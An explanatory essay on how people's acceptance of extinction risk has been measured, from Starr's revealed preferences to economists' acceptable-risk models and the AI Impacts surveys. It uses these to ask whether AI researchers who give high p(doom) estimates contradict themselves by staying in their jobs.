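# Stated and Actual Acceptance of Extinction Risk Among Researchers, and How Expert Risk Attitudes Have Been Measured

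## What does it mean to accept an extinction risk, and when do a researcher's actions contradict it?

Some researchers work on things they think could cause a catastrophe. Biologists study viruses that could start a pandemic, and many AI researchers think that future systems could cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Since the late 1960s, people who study risk have tried to measure how much danger from technology people will accept. They can ask people or look at what they do. The results often differ, but a difference doesn't always mean that somebody is being inconsistent.

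Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. In September 2026, the day after a colleague resigned in protest, he wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI smarter than the smartest humans, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger stayed in his job. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. An opinion column in Mint, *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, called the company's whole position a contradiction.

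Maybe it is. But a 10% estimate and a working day can't contradict each other without some further belief to connect them.

### Estimate, threshold, policy and conduct

A *risk estimate*, such as Hubinger's 10%, is the probability a person gives to a bad outcome. AI researchers call their estimate for existential catastrophe *p(doom)*, often without giving a date or a definition, and Axios notes that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Either way it is a forecast, and people who make the same forecast can be horrified by it or indifferent to it.

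An *acceptance threshold* is the highest probability of a bad outcome at which a person says an activity should go ahead. Hubinger's post did not give one. Two researchers who both estimate the risk at 10% might have thresholds of 20% and one in a million, and knowing more about AI would not settle which threshold is right, because choosing one is mostly an ethical judgement. *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), a review of formal risk analysis, similarly distinguishes the scientific judgements analysts make when they carry out an analysis from the ethical ones they make when they set its terms.

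A *policy preference* is a view about what a government, a company or a whole field should do, such as continue, slow down or pause. For example, CBS News reported that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

*Conduct* is what a person does, such as taking a job, running an experiment, publishing or resigning. A person can do these things while holding a frightening estimate of the risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a grant-making foundation to a job helping to design Claude's character. The same post said there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause, or help cause, humanity's extinction or disempowerment.

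The four are easy to confuse because the estimate gets nearly all the publicity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. That figure doesn't show how many of them find a 10% chance acceptable.

### Reading acceptance from accident records

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), made the best-known early attempt to find society's threshold for acceptable risk, in the journal *Science* in 1969. Rather than survey people, he used *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from what a person or society does. His key assumption, according to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, was that trial and error had already brought society to an "essentially optimum"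 balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, the existing death rate from an activity is the rate society accepts.

Starr estimated the deaths and the money value of the benefits for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, plotted one against the other, and looked for a pattern. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list three results:

- The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
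- The risk of death from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for other risks.
- Acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit. In symbols, R ∝ B³, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

Otway and Cohen then refitted the same data and got different power laws. For voluntary activities, the best fit had acceptable risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, the other three points gave roughly a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. The two fitted curves also cross, which makes a constant factor of 1,000 between them hard to defend.

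Starr's inputs were no more reliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen started from the output of the utility industry and got about $100. Starr's other evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But when Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would earn for the same work without the danger, the relationship became nearly linear.

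Better data might fix some of this, but accident records would still measure actual risks, while people choose according to the risks they perceive. A driver who wrongly thinks the road is safe has not accepted the danger recorded in the accident tables. People also choose activities for reasons that have little to do with safety. Otway and Cohen point out that while American car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have driven more simply because they could afford cars.

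Starr claimed less for his paper than some of his readers did. After the biologist Joshua Lederberg criticised it in a newspaper column, Starr replied from UCLA in January 1970 that he had described the historical balance of benefit and risk and had not advocated any standard of value. He hoped to learn what values were implicit in the trade-offs society makes.

The method has a further problem when applied to extinction, because there is no accident record. Until extinction happens, a society running a 10% risk of it produces the same statistics as a society running no risk.

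### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried the other method, collecting *stated preferences*, the preferences people report when asked, with nothing depending on their answer. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to nuclear power.

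In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with the original instructions. One group of participants rated how risky each item was and another rated how beneficial it was, each giving the lowest item a 10 and scaling the rest in proportion. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each item was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant that further safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Participants who judged the risk too high also wrote down how many times safer the item would have to be, and the researchers divided the perceived risk by that factor to get an acceptable risk. Motor vehicles, for example, had a risk score of 50, and the people who had rated risks wanted vehicles to be 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable score was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

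The 1978 participants did not think that society had found its optimum. They judged that an item should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. Starr was partly right, because the risk they considered acceptable rose with benefit, with correlations of 0.42 among people who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits. However, perceived existing risk was only weakly related to perceived benefit. Starr had identified voluntariness as the most important factor, but Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for mass death also affect which risks people tolerate.

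Survey answers about acceptable risk may be subject to *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people choose in an imagined situation and what they choose when the consequences are real. For example, someone who writes that cars should be eight times safer does not have to pay for a safer car or drive less.

Answers about acceptability also changed more over time than answers about risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put the questions to 75 Americans online in 2013, the ranking of the 30 items by risk had barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.83 with 1978). But the share of "should be safer" judgements had fallen from 50% to 25.8%, and the link between acceptable risk and benefit had disappeared. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but, on average, wanted the risk from handguns left about where it was. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities had become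 safer, which would explain some of the fall, and that the environmentally minded League members may have had stricter standards to begin with. Both samples were small, but people seem to agree much more readily on what is dangerous than on how much danger is acceptable.

Stated preferences have other weaknesses in any survey of experts. *Participation bias* is the distortion that occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. The *elicitation format*, the form in which respondents give their answers (a percentage, odds, a ranking, free text), can affect those answers. Describing the same facts in different words can also change people's judgements, which is called a *framing effect*.

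### Total risk and marginal risk

Starr and Fischhoff's group both studied whole activities, such as all driving or all nuclear power. A researcher deciding whether to go to work is deciding only about their own part in AI.

*Total risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens, given what everyone does. *Marginal risk* is the change in total risk caused by one person's or one organisation's decision. For a researcher choosing whether to stay in a job,

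marginal risk = P(catastrophe if she stays) − P(catastrophe if she leaves).

A researcher's own effect on the risk can be positive, close to zero, or negative if she makes the work safer than it would have been without her. Hubinger's 10% is a total risk, so we can't tell from it alone how much risk his staying adds or removes.

The Boeing comparison overlooks that a researcher who quits an AI lab still faces the risk, along with everyone else, whereas a passenger who refuses to board cuts the risk of dying on that flight to zero. But the comparison favors the researcher in another way, because passengers choose to fly, and nearly all the people an AI catastrophe would kill have made no such choice. Starr's factor of 1,000 for voluntary risks may not hold up, but even Otway and Cohen thought that the chance to avoid a risk is important to whether people accept it. So the small size of the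 risk a researcher adds doesn't excuse much by itself if everybody bears that risk.

### A test for contradiction

Suppose a researcher has said that an extinction risk above some level is unacceptable, or has said something that implies such a threshold, and then does something that seems to run a risk that large. An estimate of the risk is not enough, because it sets no limit on what is acceptable. The statement and the action contradict each other only if they concern the same four things.

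1. *The same outcome.* Hubinger later clarified, according to Protos' *Anthropic’s AI doomsayer worked at Ripple*, that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that his worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Work on a present model and work on self-improving AI could therefore get different verdicts.
2. *The same probability.* A threshold for total risk does not apply directly to marginal risk. The probability must also be the one the researcher believes, because nobody acts on a number they have never heard or don't credit.
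3. *The same decision-maker.* "Humanity should not run this risk" is an answer about humanity. What society does cannot show what one engineer accepts, and one engineer's job cannot show what society accepts.
4. *The same alternatives.* People answering a survey may picture a choice between building AI and a safe world without it. Anthropic describes a different choice. Slowing down would be good, the company wrote in a passage that Mint quotes, but if it let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe.

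The test takes the researcher's beliefs as given. A researcher whose beliefs are badly wrong or suspiciously convenient is open to serious criticism, but not necessarily for inconsistency.

### Three invented cases

A computer scientist says in a survey that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that humanity should accept no more than 1%. She works on software that finds fractures in X-rays, and she is sure this software could never contribute to such a catastrophe. Her job doesn't contradict her answer, because the answer was about how much risk humanity should accept from all of AI, not whether she should work on one product. If she opposed a worldwide pause on AI in a vote, that would be harder to reconcile with her answer.

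A virologist does *dual-use research*, which is done for beneficial ends but has results that could also be used to cause harm. He says he would never run an experiment with more than a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic. He puts the chance for his next experiment at one in 1,000. Nobody else is planning it, he could cancel it without penalty, and a slower method with a harmless virus would answer the same question. He runs it anyway. His action contradicts his statement because both concern the probability of the same outcome, the same person's decision and the same alternatives. His decision also adds the full one-in-1,000 risk, since there would be no risk if he cancelled. He may have overstated his caution, changed his mind or given in to impatience, so it remains unclear whether his statement or his action shows his true attitude.

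An engineer who trains the largest models at a leading AI company puts the total risk of extinction at 10%. She also says she would never take a job that raised the risk by more than one in a million. These facts alone don't show whether she is contradicting herself. If she thinks an equally good engineer would replace her within a month and nothing else would change, then she believes she adds almost no risk. If she thinks her work brings dangerous systems even slightly closer, she may be far over her limit. She may also never have considered how much risk her work adds, and so have no estimate to compare with her limit.

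Hubinger's critics know even less than this observer. They know his estimate of total risk and where he works, but he didn't say in his post how much risk he would accept or how much he thinks his own work changes the risk. The charge of contradiction is unproven without both.

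## How much extinction risk have experts said is acceptable?

Hubinger gave an estimate but no limit. Few people have put a number on the extinction risk they would accept. Most of the numbers that exist come from calculations of what humanity ought to accept, made by a physicist, a futures researcher and a few economists. They range from below 10⁻²² per year to more than 90%.

### Limits from safety rules and duties

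In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, writing about particle colliders, complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. He started from British rules on nuclear waste, which by his reading did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. He reasoned that killing all six billion people then alive would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent regulator should want the probability to be at least a billion times smaller, which means no more than 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

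Kent then counted future people. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left, then 10¹⁷ lives are at stake. That is ten million times the number alive at once, and it lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He thought an acceptable risk should be well below even these figures, though he conceded that counting future people was controversial, partly because it is unclear who is harmed when people are never born.

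He also conceded part of another objection, that he had counted the costs and left out the benefits. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a tiny chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. (Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly had a wartime limit of three in a million.)

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, began with what people owe to their successors. He turned three duties into numbers:

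- *Fairness* between generations.
- *Unfinished business*, the idea that humanity has projects it should get the chance to complete. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out how young some of them are: quantum mechanics is about 100 years old, and the decoding of the human genome about 20.
- *Maintaining options*, so that later generations can choose their own path.

All the resulting limits were at or below 10⁻²⁰. Duties to distant generations lead to very small limits because yearly risks accumulate. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to a 63% chance of extinction over a million years.

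If Tonn's 10⁻²⁰ is a yearly limit on total risk, natural risks already exceed it. Kent cites a chance of about 10⁻⁸ per year that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth, which could plausibly wipe out humanity. That is a trillion times the limit. The limit could still apply to the risk that people add, or serve as a reason to reduce existing risks. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, took up the second idea and set out six levels of response for a society over its limit, from doing nothing to an "extreme war footing", with whole economies organised around reducing the risk of extinction.

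### The economists' gamble

Economists also count the benefits of AI. They imagine a planner who chooses for everyone and wants as much wellbeing as possible. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calls the planner's problem "the Oppenheimer Question". If all goes well, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. The planner must decide how large a chance to accept.

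Let W₀ be the value of the future without the AI, and W₁ the value of the future with it if nothing goes wrong. Extinction counts as zero. The planner accepts a probability of extinction p if

(1 − p) × W₁ ≥ W₀,

so the acceptance threshold is

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The planner accepts a risk of up to 50% if the good future is twice as valuable as the ordinary one, but only about 1% if it is 1% more valuable. The limit therefore depends on how much better life gets when people become much richer. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, a formula that turns consumption into wellbeing.

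Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no upper limit. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. If γ is above 1, wellbeing levels off towards an upper limit as consumption grows.

The functions also need a scale, which the economist Charles Jones sets in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) using the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

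Suppose AI would immediately and permanently make everyone 55 times richer, and nothing else would ever change. Set today's consumption, c, at 1.

With logarithmic utility, wellbeing is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is therefore 6 today and about 10 at 55 times today's consumption, because ln 55 is about 4. The planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

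If utility levels off (γ = 2), wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing today is again 6, and at 55 times today's consumption it is 7 − 1/55, or about 6.98. The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 6/6.98, or about 14%.

The two formulas give the same value to life today and to one more dollar today, but they value great wealth differently. In the second, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only one in seven. The first has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1.

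His best-known result, a one-in-three risk, comes from a slightly different setup, in which AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and the planner can switch it off at any time. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk is 33%. (This is lower than the 40% above because the planner stops once another year is no longer worth its risk, which happens before the gamble as a whole becomes a bad one.) With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk for a 57% increase in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. Because the one-in-three figure depends on a made-up risk and a particular utility function, it would be a mistake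 to quote it as an economist's view of how much AI risk is tolerable.

Jones's second model is closer to the real choice, because the economy grows at 2% a year even without AI and the risk comes all at once. These are the highest risks of extinction that the planner accepts:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
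| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the limits in the first two columns are low partly because people would eventually get rich without AI. The last column is high because the ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, which makes a steady stream of good years worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. So a planner who gained only the extra years would still accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

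Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the limit for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. Kent and Tonn thought that counting future people makes almost any extinction risk unacceptable, but in Jones's model that holds only if the risky technology doesn't offer those people very large benefits.

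The mortality result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. For a selfish individual, the two are the same. Jones acknowledges that many people feel they are different, and that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason for the difference: people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but children are no protection against extinction.

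### Why similar models give very different limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply the same rule to an AI that takes over economic decision-making. In their model, consumption grows at up to 40% a year if the AI's goals match humanity's, compared with 1.75% without the AI, and everyone dies immediately if they don't match. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% under logarithmic utility, 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about one in 87,000 at a risk aversion of 2. (The paper's text has 0.0028% instead of 0.28%, but its table and formulas give 0.28%.)

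Jones's planner, also with a risk aversion of 2, accepted an extinction risk of several per cent. Growth rates can't explain the gap, since even infinite consumption raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model to only 7.1%. The gap comes from how good each model assumes life already is.

Both models depend on a level of consumption at which living is no better than being dead. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, that level is one seventh of current American consumption. Growiec and Prettner define it as subsistence, but their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then cost less than a dollar a year. People would also already be 99.998% of the way to the formula's ceiling on well-being, so AI could make them almost no better off. Using Jones's starting point in Growiec and Prettner's formula, with everything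 else unchanged, raises the limit on acceptable risk from one in 87,000 to about 8%.

Jones's starting point implies that people living on less than about $5,700 a year, one seventh of $40,000, would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and don't seem to think so. The limit on acceptable risk collapses in both models when logarithmic utility is replaced by utility with a ceiling, and the reason is clear, so that finding is robust. The size of the drop depends on an assumption about poverty that neither model gets right.

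Because of discounting, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model can accept even an AI that is certain to cause extinction, if extinction is far enough away. With the same growth and discount rates as before, extinction must be at least 42 years away under logarithmic utility and 196 years away at a risk aversion of 1.5. Someone who counts future lives as Kent does would reject the AI in both cases.

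Growiec and Prettner warn that in practice a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide whether to take the gamble, and they may be far less averse to existential risk than most people. Ordinary people may also disagree with each other. Jones points out that people in poor countries gain more from growth, so they might accept risks that rich people would refuse.

A risk below the limit can still be worth reducing. Jones (2025) asked how much a purely selfish society should spend to reduce an AI extinction risk of between 0 and 2%. He ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how well the spending works. The best amount averaged 8% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

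### Asking people for a limit

All of these limits are what a hypothetical planner or a consistent regulator would accept. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked for predictions, such as the probability of a catastrophe. Those predictions don't show how much risk the researchers would accept.

They cite one survey that came closer to asking about acceptance, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). When asked about priorities, 77% chose designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. The other 23% chose AGI. Most respondents therefore wanted risk weighed against benefit, but each could decide what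 "acceptable" meant. Kent's limit of 10⁻²² would be compatible with the first option, and so would the 35% limit of Jones's logarithmic planner.

O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey of 4,260 AI researchers found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. This also leaves open how much extinction risk they would accept, since either view is compatible with any limit. None of these surveys asked AI researchers for the highest probability of extinction they would accept, so other people have mostly inferred acceptance from the researchers' risk estimates or their continued work.

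In one informal online poll of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, the median answer was that a p(doom) of 1% is enough to make developing AGI unacceptable. Only five to seven people answered, and one of them set the limit at 80%, on the grounds that people might still live well after losing control to AI and that a pause could become permanent. A critic objected that to name an acceptable probability is to say how many people you are willing to kill. By that reckoning, even a 0.01% risk of extinction means about 800,000 deaths on average. The obvious reply, which is Jones's mortality argument, is that billions of people will also die over the next century if AI doesn't cure them.

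The public has had more opportunity than experts to say how much risk is acceptable. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians questioned in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel adds that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

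The article behind those ratios gives two figures for aviation, a one-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths per year. The lowest forecast it cites is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is about one in 3,750 a year when spread over 75 years. If we treat the catastrophe as certain death, the risk from a year of AI is 8,000 times the risk from a single flight, but 800 times the annual risk for someone who takes ten flights a year.

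The figure of 4,000 seems to come from deaths per year. Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. With about 300 people on each, that is roughly 550,000 deaths a year, or 3,650 times aviation's 150. Comparing annual figures is fair, but the ratio still depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. A 2% chance over 75 years averages 550,000 deaths a year only if the catastrophe would kill about two billion people. The ratio would be about 14,000 if it killed everyone and about 1,400 if it killed a tenth of humanity. Noetel doesn't show how he got the figure of 30,000. If he used the same calculation, he assumed a risk of about 15%, which is within the range of 2% to 25% that he gives for AI researchers and company heads.

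Even the smallest of these ratios is large, but the 94% may not have been setting a limit on extinction risk. Someone who wants AI systems to be as safe as airliners may be thinking of a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, not of everything AI might do by 2100.

Another SARA question comes much closer to measuring an acceptance threshold. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Jones's planner would accept that deal, because on the assumptions of his second model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 years justifies a risk of about 8% by itself. Perhaps the Australians who refused think that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. They may also not have believed the offer, since only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

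## How likely do AI researchers think extinction is, and how were they asked?

People who quote AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk mostly use the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the mean was about 18%.

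Whether those numbers tell us what AI researchers think depends on who replied and what they were replying to.

### Who replied

In every round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents for the 2016 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two rounds. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 people answered (17%). In 2023 they added four more venues and wrote to every author whose email address they could find, reaching 18,459 working addresses and getting 2,778 responses (15%).

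For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, according to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The "AI researchers" here are therefore recent authors at six academic venues, and few of them specialise in AI's long-run effects. In 2023, only about 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

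### What they had to answer

To keep the survey short, Grace's team gave each person only a random selection of the questions, but in 2022 and 2023 all participants got a question about the long run. They had to assume that there will at some point be *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

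Each participant also got one of three questions that dealt with extinction directly. All three treated permanent and severe disempowerment as a similar outcome.

- The *general question* was how likely future AI advances are to cause this. It had no deadline.
- The *loss-of-control question* was how likely it is to happen because humans cannot control advanced AI.
- The *100-year question*, new in 2023, was the general question with a deadline of 100 years.

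Each respondent got one of the three questions at random, so the groups should have been similar, and any large difference between their answers probably came from the wording. The 2023 medians were 5% for the general and 100-year questions and 10% for the loss-of-control question.

That year 1,321 people answered the general question and about 660 answered each of the others. In 2022 only 149 people were asked the general question and 162 the loss-of-control question, so that year's extinction figures are much less reliable than the survey's total of 738 researchers might suggest.

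### How much the answers moved

The five-outcome question has the longest record. The median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Researchers also came to expect powerful AI sooner over this period, with the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moving from 2060 to 2047.

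The median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but researchers may not have become twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, and presumably few pick 7%. If nearly half the answers are 10% or higher and most of the others are 5% or lower, a small shift is enough to double the median.

Across the three extinction questions, about 47% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and Portfolio reports 51% for 2024. That increase is modest, but probably more than sampling noise in groups of this size. The mean answer to the general question also rose, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

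### The spread behind the median

The 2024 answers go as high as 100%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a median of 10%, with a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 1% or less and another quarter putting it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Jones's cautious planner, with a risk aversion of 2, would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. This planner would build the AI based on the estimates of the least worried quarter of researchers but, if we treat disempowerment as being as bad as extinction, would refuse based on the estimates of at least half of them.

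Many researchers also see some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they don't divide cleanly into believers in doom and believers in progress. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Asking for a percentage also makes it hard for people to answer that nobody can know. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk up to 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, said 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said far too little was known to make any estimate.

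### The people who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not respond. Among those who did, 47% gave a risk of 10% or more. The share for the whole group could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to 92%, if all of them would have. The survey answers alone can't rule out either extreme, though nobody believes them. Evidence about how nonrespondents differ from respondents narrows the range.

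Grace and colleagues tried to prevent participation bias and later checked for it. Their invitations described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about extinction would be less likely to affect whether they took part. In a pilot with two small groups, the group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. On average, 96% of participants who saw a question about AI answered it.

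The team then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in employment, with people working in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list.

These gaps would distort the result only if the missing groups held different opinions, and mostly they don't seem to. The median extinction estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with 20 or more years in their field.

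This is decent evidence against the simplest kinds of bias, such as a sample full of graduate students, but weaker evidence against the bias critics worry about, which is that researchers interested in extinction risk may have been more likely to respond. Two researchers with the same job and number of citations may react very differently to an email from AI Impacts, and no public database records their interest in the subject. The emails also linked to the earlier, widely publicized surveys, so anyone who followed the links could have guessed that they would be asked about extinction.

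A low share of respondents had thought a great deal about AI's social impacts, which is reassuring because it limits how many could have been committed campaigners. But we don't know the share among those who didn't respond.

### The missing frontier labs

The researchers whose conduct is most criticized work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, and are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' surveys. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' own explanation that these companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds names. An alignment researcher at Anthropic who never submits to a conference will not be invited, whatever the response rate.

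This could push the result in either direction. The matching medians for industry and academia don't show which, because "industry" covers any company that employs a published AI researcher.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviews show that some people inside the labs hold very high estimates, but not how common such people are, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

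### Other samples, other numbers

Different groups give very different answers to similar questions:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2019 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
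| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% band |

The first three rows are from studies by other teams, which Grace and colleagues cite for comparison. The 88 superforecasters who took part are people with unusually good records at predicting events. They know less about AI than the AI experts but more about forecasting, and we can't tell from a survey of opinions which kind of knowledge matters more here. Some of the difference from the AI Impacts figures also comes from the outcome being asked about, since extinction alone must be less likely than extinction or disempowerment.

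The Harvard audience shows how strongly self-selection can affect a result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, the audience's mean estimate before the event was already 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The two groups answered more than two years apart, in different formats and with slightly different wording, but people who attend an evening event on existential risk from AI are not a representative sample of any wider group.

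The safety leaders were attending a summit of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their mean estimate was 34%. They are well informed, and their answers are good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe. But many of them presumably chose this work because they already thought the risk was high, so their answers also can't be taken as expert opinion in general.

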